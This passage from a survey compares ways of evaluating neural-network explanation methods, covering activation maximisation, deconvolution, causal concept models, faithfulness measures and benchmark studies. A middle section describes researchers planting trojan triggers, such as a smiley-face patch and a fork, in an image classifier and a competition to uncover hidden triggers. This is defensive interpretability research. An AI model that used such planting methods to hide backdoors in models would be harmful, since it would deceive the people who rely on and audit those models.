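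ROAR needs a ranking of pixels, so it cannot score an optimised image or a table of concept effects. Removing a concept inside a network, like removing pixels from an image, may give the later layers activations that no photograph would produce. Retraining those layers would adapt them to the new activations, but they could also learn to rely on other concepts.

### Choices that scores do not capture

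Researchers make many decisions before they can score a method. Nguyen and colleagues chose the settings for their image generator by judging which pictures looked best, and Harradon and colleagues adjusted their autoencoders until the output "seemed reasonable". If researchers spend a week adjusting one method and an hour adjusting another, the comparison partly measures their effort. Dembinsky and colleagues add that many papers support a method with a few selected examples, which may be its best results.

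Researchers also choose how to name each concept. If another researcher looked at the images for Harradon and colleagues' outline concept and called it "upright edges", its effect would still be 0.097, but the explanation would suggest that a lamp post could help to trigger the detector. An ablation score would be the same under either name, although the two names would lead readers to expect different mistakes.

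Akhtar (2023), in *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling*, warns of a related problem. When people attach a separate module to a network to explain it, the explanation can describe the module's behaviour instead of the network's. Comparing only how the outputs look would not reveal this problem, or errors in Harradon and colleagues' autoencoders.

### When explanation methods disagree

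These difficulties matter more because different methods often reach different conclusions. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use explanation methods. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

Krishna and colleagues measured the disagreement between methods using rank correlation, which is 1 when two methods rank all the features in the same order and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated. For an image classifier, the correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which both estimate importance by altering groups of neighbouring pixels. It was 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which rank individual pixels. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a few large regions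 are much easier to rank consistently than thousands of pixels.

On data about criminal defendants, which had only seven features, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and the gradient multiplied by the input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but the two pairs agreed poorly with each other. Picard and colleagues found the same division in their proofs, where one pair is best when pixels are replaced with noise and the other when they are replaced with zeros. At least some of the disagreement therefore probably arises because the methods correctly measure different things.

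In 86% of responses to a follow-up survey, practitioners faced with conflicting explanations either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the conflict. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that explanation methods agree about them, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

These studies compare methods that all score input features. Activation maximisation and causal concept models don't produce such scores, so someone has to interpret their outputs before even measuring whether they disagree.

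### When the scores disagree

The scores used to compare these methods also disagree, so choosing the method with the best score does not solve the problem. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that any two of three established measures of faithfulness can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

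Two of the measures apply to an explanation that selects a set of features, $R$. If $s(x)$ is the network's score for the full input, $x^R$ is the input with only those features, and $x^{\setminus R}$ is the input without them, then

$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^R), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$$

A faithful explanation should have low sufficiency, because the selected features nearly reproduce the score, and high comprehensiveness, because removing them lowers it.

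Imagine a detector that gives a pedestrian probability of 0.6 if it finds a head or feet, 0.9 if it also finds a street, and 0.1 if it finds only a street. For a photograph with all three, the probability is 0.9. We can compare two explanations, "head" and "street":

| Explanation | Probability with it alone | Sufficiency | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |
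| Street | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The two measures rank the head and the street differently, though neither measure is mistaken. The head is the better explanation by sufficiency because it can support most of the prediction by itself. But the feet can replace the head, while nothing in the photograph can replace the street, so the street is the better explanation by comprehensiveness.

The third measure, infidelity, applies to explanations that give every feature a numerical importance. It uses those numbers to predict how altering the input will change the score, and averages the squared errors. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. Researchers also have to decide what an explanation is meant to show about the network, which changes to the input would test that, and how to combine the results.

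*Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites research showing that the method ranked highest by one measure is often ranked lowest by another. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports disagreements between the measures ROAR, ROAD, insertion and deletion. It also reports that a deliberately wrong heatmap called Fake-CAM can outscore leading methods on existing measures.

A review by Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 papers that proposed a measure of explanation quality or a variant of one, and sorted the measures into 41 groups. It found no consensus on when to use which measure, and few measures came with a threshold for a good explanation. Researchers had applied 25 of the groups to methods that score input features, but only six to concept explanations. The review considers 15 groups usable, at least in principle, for every type of explanation, but these include running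 time and explanation length, which don't measure whether an explanation is correct.

### Fixing a shared task

Researchers might still be able to compare these methods by choosing a task that every method could help with. For example, they could train two pedestrian detectors, one of which relies on lamp posts, and ask people to identify that detector from the output of one method. An optimised image might contain a lamp post, a projection might highlight one, and a causal concept model might give lamp posts a large effect. Researchers could then compare all three methods by the percentage of correct answers. Gilpin and colleagues include this kind of bias detection among their recommended evaluations.

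This is a good reply, but the percentage measures the method together with its presentation and the people using it, so a method with a clear display could outscore one with a more accurate estimate. The choice of task can also determine which method scores best. Asking which photograph will excite a unit most favours an optimised image over an effect size, while asking how far the pedestrian probability will fall without a head favours the effect size. A planted lamp post may also be easier to find than the mixed concepts that networks learn for themselves.

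The purpose of an explanation can narrow the choice of task without settling it. US lenders that refuse a loan must send a notice listing the principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues found that this setting justified some of the choices in a bank's proposed procedure for selecting the reasons but left others open. Pedestrian detectors have no such legal rules, so an engineer who wants to correct a particular error and a scientist who wants to catalogue a network's concepts could reasonably choose different tests.

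The table sets out what each family needs and provides, along with a test that suits its own question.

| | Activation maximisation | Deconvolution | Causal concept model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input needed | A network and a chosen unit; some versions also need an image generator or reference photographs | A network, one photograph and a chosen activation | A network, many photographs and a set of extracted or labelled concepts |
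| Output | One or more synthetic images per unit | One picture per photograph and activation | A table of effect sizes |
| Question answered | What excites this unit most? | Which pixels in this photograph produced this activation? | How would the output change if someone altered this concept? |
| Natural test | Can people use the image to predict how the unit responds to new photographs? | Does the picture change with the chosen unit, and does covering the marked pixels lower the activation? | Do the predicted effects match the changes in the real network's output on new photographs? |
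| Main failure | The image excites the unit in a way that ordinary photographs do not | The picture traces the photograph whichever unit the researcher chooses | The concept has the wrong name, or the effect belongs to the added model and not the network |

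## What have direct comparisons found?

A few studies have compared explanation methods on a common scale, usually by removing or planting something and measuring the effect. The best-known date from 2015 to 2024 and used networks that are now old, so their results are more useful for judging the methods than for understanding current models. Each study covers only some of the methods.

### Removing the pixels that a heatmap ranks highest

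Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, compared three ways of making a heatmap: deconvolution, the gradient, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP divides the class score among the pixels. It works backwards from the output, and each unit shares the relevance it receives among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If input $i$ has activation $a_i$ and weight $w_{ij}$, its contribution to unit $j$ is $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$, and the basic rule is

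$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j$$

The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixels' relevance values add up to the class score. In practice, the sum is approximate because a constant is added to the denominator to avoid dividing by numbers close to zero.

If a unit has inputs of 2 and 1 with weights of 3 and −1, the inputs contribute 6 and −1, and the activation is 5. LRP gives the inputs 6 and −1, which add up to the activation. The gradient gives 3 and −1, and the deconvnet gives 15 and −5. The deconvnet would discard the −5 at the next ReLU, so it cannot show evidence against a class. When Samek and colleagues used LRP to explain how far an image of a handwritten 3 resembled a 9, LRP marked the missing stroke at the upper left as evidence against a 9.

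To test the heatmaps, they divided each image into squares of 9×9 pixels and replaced the squares with random values, starting with the one the heatmap ranked highest. They stopped after 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image. The measure is the average fall in the class score $f$:

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \big[f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\big]\Big\rangle$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements, $L$ is the number of replacements, and the angle brackets mean an average over images. If the score falls from 10 to 6 and then to 5, the result is (0 + 4 + 5)/3 = 3. A higher value means the heatmap ranked important squares nearer the top.

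The researchers used 5,040 images each from ImageNet and two scene datasets. LRP did best on all three datasets. Deconvolution came second and clearly beat a random order, while the gradient came last and did worse than a random order on one of the scene datasets.

One of the researchers, Sebastian Bach, had also led the work that introduced LRP, but the team kept LRP's original settings instead of tuning them for this test. A more serious concern is that random squares make an image unlike anything in the training data, a problem ROAR was later designed to address. The result also doesn't rebut the finding that deconvolution's picture barely depends on the chosen unit, because a picture that merely outlines the main object would also beat a random order. Samek and colleagues started the reverse pass from the class score, so they did not test projections of hidden units. They also did not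 test either of the other two families.

### Removing parts of synthetic birds

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) avoided unfamiliar inputs by drawing their own images for *FunnyBirds*. They designed 50 species of cartoon-like birds, each with a unique combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. They could redraw any bird without a given part, and they removed random parts from half of the 50,000 training images to get the networks used to incomplete birds. They defined a part's true importance as how far the class score falls when that part is missing.

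To compare different kinds of explanation, they converted each one into an importance for every part. For a heatmap, they added up the values over the part's pixels. They calculated the rank correlation $\rho$ between these importances and the true ones, and rescaled it to $(1 + \rho)/2$, so 0.5 means no relationship. Suppose removing the beak, wings and tail lowers the score by 4, 2 and 1, and a heatmap gives them importances of 10, 3 and 5. The heatmap ranks the wings and tail in the wrong order, so the correlation is 0.5 and the rescaled score is 0.75.

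| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| RISE (covers random parts of the image many times) | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Gradient multiplied by the input | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

The 0.79 for RISE was the highest among the study's 24 combinations of method and network, but it corresponds to a correlation of only 0.58. The methods were better at identifying the parts that mattered than at ranking them. The best method changed with the network, so a comparison on one network may not hold for another.

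The overall scores are less useful. LIME scored about 0.3 out of 1 on every network, although it identified the important parts well. Its output only marks regions as important or not, so it received zero on two of the three components of the overall score. Hesse and colleagues advise caution in comparing different types of explanation and doubt that a single number is enough.

The comparison included none of the three families of methods. It could have included a deconvnet, whose picture gives a total for each part of the bird, or a causal concept model that estimates each part's effect. It could not have included activation maximisation, because the image that method produces does not correspond to any particular bird.

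### Planting a trigger in a classifier

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested methods on a debugging task with a known answer. They planted 12 "trojans" in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, each a deliberate fault that makes the network give a particular wrong answer when a trigger appears. Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley face that changed the answer to "bullfrog". Four were visual styles, such as the texture of jelly beans, and four were ordinary objects, such as a fork that changed the answer to "cicada". The patches worked on 92–98% of test images and the objects on 31–43%.

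The researchers tested 16 attribution methods, including the deconvnet and guided backpropagation, on photographs containing the patches. They measured the correlation between each heatmap and the patch's true position, using an edge detector as a baseline. Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods beat it slightly on average, but the deconvnet and guided backpropagation did not.

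They also tested nine methods that synthesise or search for images without access to any photograph with a trigger. For each method, 100 people saw ten images per trojan and tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Four of the nine were versions of activation maximisation. They differed in how they represented the image (as Fourier waves or as the output of a small network) and in whether they maximised hidden units or the output unit for the wrong class.

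Casper and colleagues combined activation maximisation with intervention to study hidden units. They doubled the activation of each neuron in the second-to-last layer, found the ten that raised the wrong class's score most, and made an optimised image for each. These images helped people less than images for the output unit did. The researchers suggest that a network recognises a trigger through many neurons together, and that images of single neurons also contain distracting features.

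Maximising the output unit with the small network was among the more successful methods, while the Fourier versions did not convincingly succeed. The best method helped people find the trigger only 49% of the time, and no method was generally successful with styles.

The researchers conclude that synthesis tools "do more with less" than attribution tools, since they need no example of the trigger. This is a reasonable point about usefulness, but the study scored the two groups differently. Nobody tried to identify a trigger from a heatmap, and a person looking at the photograph could see the smiley face without one. The study therefore included activation maximisation and deconvolution but did not compare them directly, and it did not test a causal concept model. Networks also tend to learn trojans strongly, so ordinary faults may be harder to find.

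### The 2024 competition

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest based on the same network. One challenge was to beat the 49% record, and an entry called RFLA-Gen2 did so. Another was to identify four trojans whose triggers (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant) the organisers had kept secret.

| Entry | What it produces | Correct guesses | Wrong guesses |
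|---|---|---|---|
| TextCAVs | A list of words to which the class is sensitive | 4 of 4 | – |
| RFLA-Gen2 | Generated patches that cause the wrong answer | 4 of 4 | – |
| Prototype Generation | Images made by activation maximisation | 3 of 4 | Christmas tree, for the potted plant |
| FEUD | Synthesised triggers with captions, refined by an image generator | 3 of 4 | Basket, for the carrot |
| SNAFUE | Real image patches that cause the wrong answer | 1 of 4 | Barrel, white dog, boxing gloves |

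TextCAVs is a version of TCAV that uses CLIP to get a concept's direction from text, as Canizales and colleagues' method does. It compares the faulty network with an ordinary one and lists the concepts the faulty one is more sensitive to. For example, a word like "carrot" should stand out for the class "drum" because an ordinary network is unlikely to connect the two.

This is the closest of these studies to a direct comparison between activation maximisation and a concept method, but the difference between three and four correct guesses is too small to rank the two methods. The contestants made the guesses themselves and could use any means, so their skill and effort also affected the results. TextCAVs had the advantage of an ordinary network to compare against. Like a TCAV score, its output doesn't show what would happen if someone removed the carrot.

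Prototype Generation describes a weakness of activation maximisation for this task. Maximising the score for "drum" mostly produces the features of ordinary drums, which can hide a subtler trigger. The paper uses a modified objective to reduce this problem, but it is still visible in the resulting images. Style triggers remained hard to find with every method.

*Visual-TCAV* (2024) compares a concept method with heatmaps, using networks trained on photographs with or without written tags. The test is similar to Kim and colleagues' caption test. For a network trained without tags, the concept explanations matched the expected answer, while heatmaps from integrated gradients and Grad-CAM left the answer unclear. The comparison covers only two classes, cucumbers and taxis, and the expected answer is approximate.

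### Editing restaurant reviews

In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) tested estimates of a concept's effect on language models. They paid people to rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews so that each rewrite changed only one aspect (food, service, ambience or noise). A review that praised the lobster but complained about the waiter might become one that criticised both. Other people then checked the aspects in the resulting 15,089 texts and rated each text from one to five stars.

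For a language model trained to predict the ratings, the true effect of an edit is the difference between the model's outputs for the two versions of the review. In BERT, changing the food from bad to good raised the predicted rating by an average of 1.90 stars, and it raised people's ratings by 1.84. Changing the service raised the model's rating by 1.42 stars but people's by only 0.98. A method that explains the model should estimate the effect of service as 1.42, even though 0.98 better describes people's ratings.

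Each explanation method had to predict the effect of an edit, meaning the changes in the probabilities of the five ratings, without seeing the edited review. The table gives the methods' average errors for BERT, so lower is better. The direction error measures only whether the method got the direction of the effect right, the size error measures only its size, and the combined error includes both.

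| Method | Direction | Size | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random answer | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Baseline: output for another real review with the desired aspects | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| S-Learner: simple model that predicts the output from the aspects | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| INLP: removes the concept's directions from the activations | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| CausaLM: retrains the language model to forget the concept | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
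| Average difference between reviews with and without the concept | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| TCAV, adapted to give an effect size | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| ConceptSHAP: divides the prediction among the concepts | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1.25 |

The baseline finds another review with the desired aspects and assumes the model would respond the same way to the edited review. It had the smallest error on the size of the effect and was close to the best on its direction. Only S-Learner had a clearly lower combined error. Neither method uses the language model's internals, so a good estimate of an effect is not evidence that a method has found where the model represents the concept.

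TCAV is at a disadvantage in this comparison because it does not receive the direction of the edit. Unlike the baseline and S-Learner, it cannot distinguish an edit that improves the food from one that makes it worse. TCAV also did better on size in a simpler version of the task with only positive and negative ratings.

CEBaB tests methods on the question that causal concept models address, but Abraham and colleagues did not include a model like Harradon and colleagues', which extracts its own concepts. They did not test activation maximisation or deconvolution either. CEBaB's concepts are four named aspects of a restaurant review, which are much easier to specify than the concepts in an image classifier.

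A successor, *LIBERTy* (2026), scores concept explanations of large language models. It uses a fully specified causal model of how the data arise, so changing one concept also changes whatever depends on it. It compares explanations of single predictions with effects on single texts, and general explanations with average effects, so that a method isn't marked wrong for estimating a different kind of effect. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) uses concept effects to check whether the reasons a language model gives for its answers actually influence them. Both papers concern concept effects in text, so neither helps to rank the three families.

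### Drawing what a label describes

The tests so far measure whether a method finds an important feature or estimates its effect, while *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a neuron's name is right. If a method labels a neuron "submarine", an image generator produces 50 images of submarines, and the researchers compare the neuron's activations on them with its activations on a varied set of photographs. Their main measure is AUC, which Görgün and colleagues also used for VITAL's images. Here it is the share of pairs, each with one generated image and one photograph, in which the generated image has the higher activation. If two generated images give activations of 5 and 7 and three photographs give 1, 2 and 6, the generated image is higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83.

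They checked the measure on output units, whose correct labels are known from their classes. Across four networks, correct labels scored 0.98–0.99 and random labels 0.44–0.49. They then tested three automatic labelling methods on 50 hidden neurons from each of several networks. The results for networks trained on ImageNet photographs were:

| Network | INVERT | CLIP-Dissect | MILAN |
|---|---|---|---|
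| ResNet-18 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.59 |

INVERT chooses its labels by maximising AUC, so comparing methods by AUC favours it. MILAN may have scored low partly because it often gives labels such as "white areas", which are hard for the image generator to draw. Labels for neurons in earlier layers generally scored worse, perhaps for the same reason.

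A label can score highly and still be incomplete. A neuron that responds to both cats' faces and car fronts would score well as "cat face", because the drawings of cats would activate it more than most photographs do. The score also does not measure whether the neuron affects the output.

CoSy's comparison included none of the three families, but CoSy could be used to check the names that people give after looking at an optimised image or a deconvnet's projections. It could also have been used to test the names "feet" and "outline" in Harradon and colleagues' model.

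*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) proposes two more scores for concept explanations of image classifiers. One measures whether a direction matches its concept, and the other whether the concept matches the class. The paper also introduces a new method that does well on these scores, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

### A test for all three families

No published study appears to test activation maximisation, deconvolution and a causal concept model together. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2016) sorts visualisation methods into three classes and provides code for each, but does not test them.

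A fair test would need a network in which researchers know what a unit responds to and how much it affects the output. They could build one from a pedestrian detector:

1. Train one small network to detect traffic cones and another to detect suitcases.
2. Add their outputs to the detector as two extra feature maps. Connect the cone map directly to the pedestrian score with a weight of 2, and the suitcase map with a weight of 0.
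3. Collect photographs in which cones and suitcases usually appear together, and make edited copies without one or the other.
4. Cut both connections and check that removing a cone or a suitcase then has almost no effect on the score.

Suppose a photograph contains both objects, the cone map has an average activation of 1.5, and the scores are 3 for "pedestrian" and 1 for "no pedestrian". The cone contributes 2 × 1.5 = 3 to the pedestrian score. Removing it lowers that score to 0 and the probability from 88% to 27%, while removing the suitcase changes nothing. Each method would then have to produce the following:

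| Method | Output needed to pass | Output that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Activation maximisation | Images from which people can name the cone and the suitcase, at least as well as they can from the photographs that excite each map most | An unrecognisable image, or one that shows both objects for a single map |
| Deconvolution | A picture of the cone when the reverse pass starts from the cone map, and of the suitcase when it starts from the suitcase map | Much the same picture from both maps |
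| Causal concept model | A fall of about 3 in the score without the cone and about 0 without the suitcase, with similar accuracy on new photographs | A large effect for the suitcase because it usually appears with a cone |

These are separate tests, so passing them would not show how the methods compare with each other. To compare them, researchers could show different groups of people the output of one method, two methods or all three, and ask them to predict the pedestrian score after someone removes an object from a new photograph. The average error would be the common measure, as in CEBaB.

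With activation maximisation or deconvolution alone, people should still have to guess, because the pictures do not depend on the weights of 2 and 0. A causal concept model that lists an effect of 3 for "feature 6" would not help much either, since people would not know which object to connect with that feature. The combinations should do better, and the results would show how much each method adds to the others.

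A network's own concepts rarely have a dedicated feature map, so this version of the test is easier than real use. In a harder version, researchers could plant the cone through the training labels, as in the trojan experiments. The edited photographs would still show the cone's true effect, but nobody would know in advance which units represent it. Researchers would have to find those units before they could use activation maximisation or deconvolution, and a causal concept model would have to extract the cone as a concept before it could estimate the effect.
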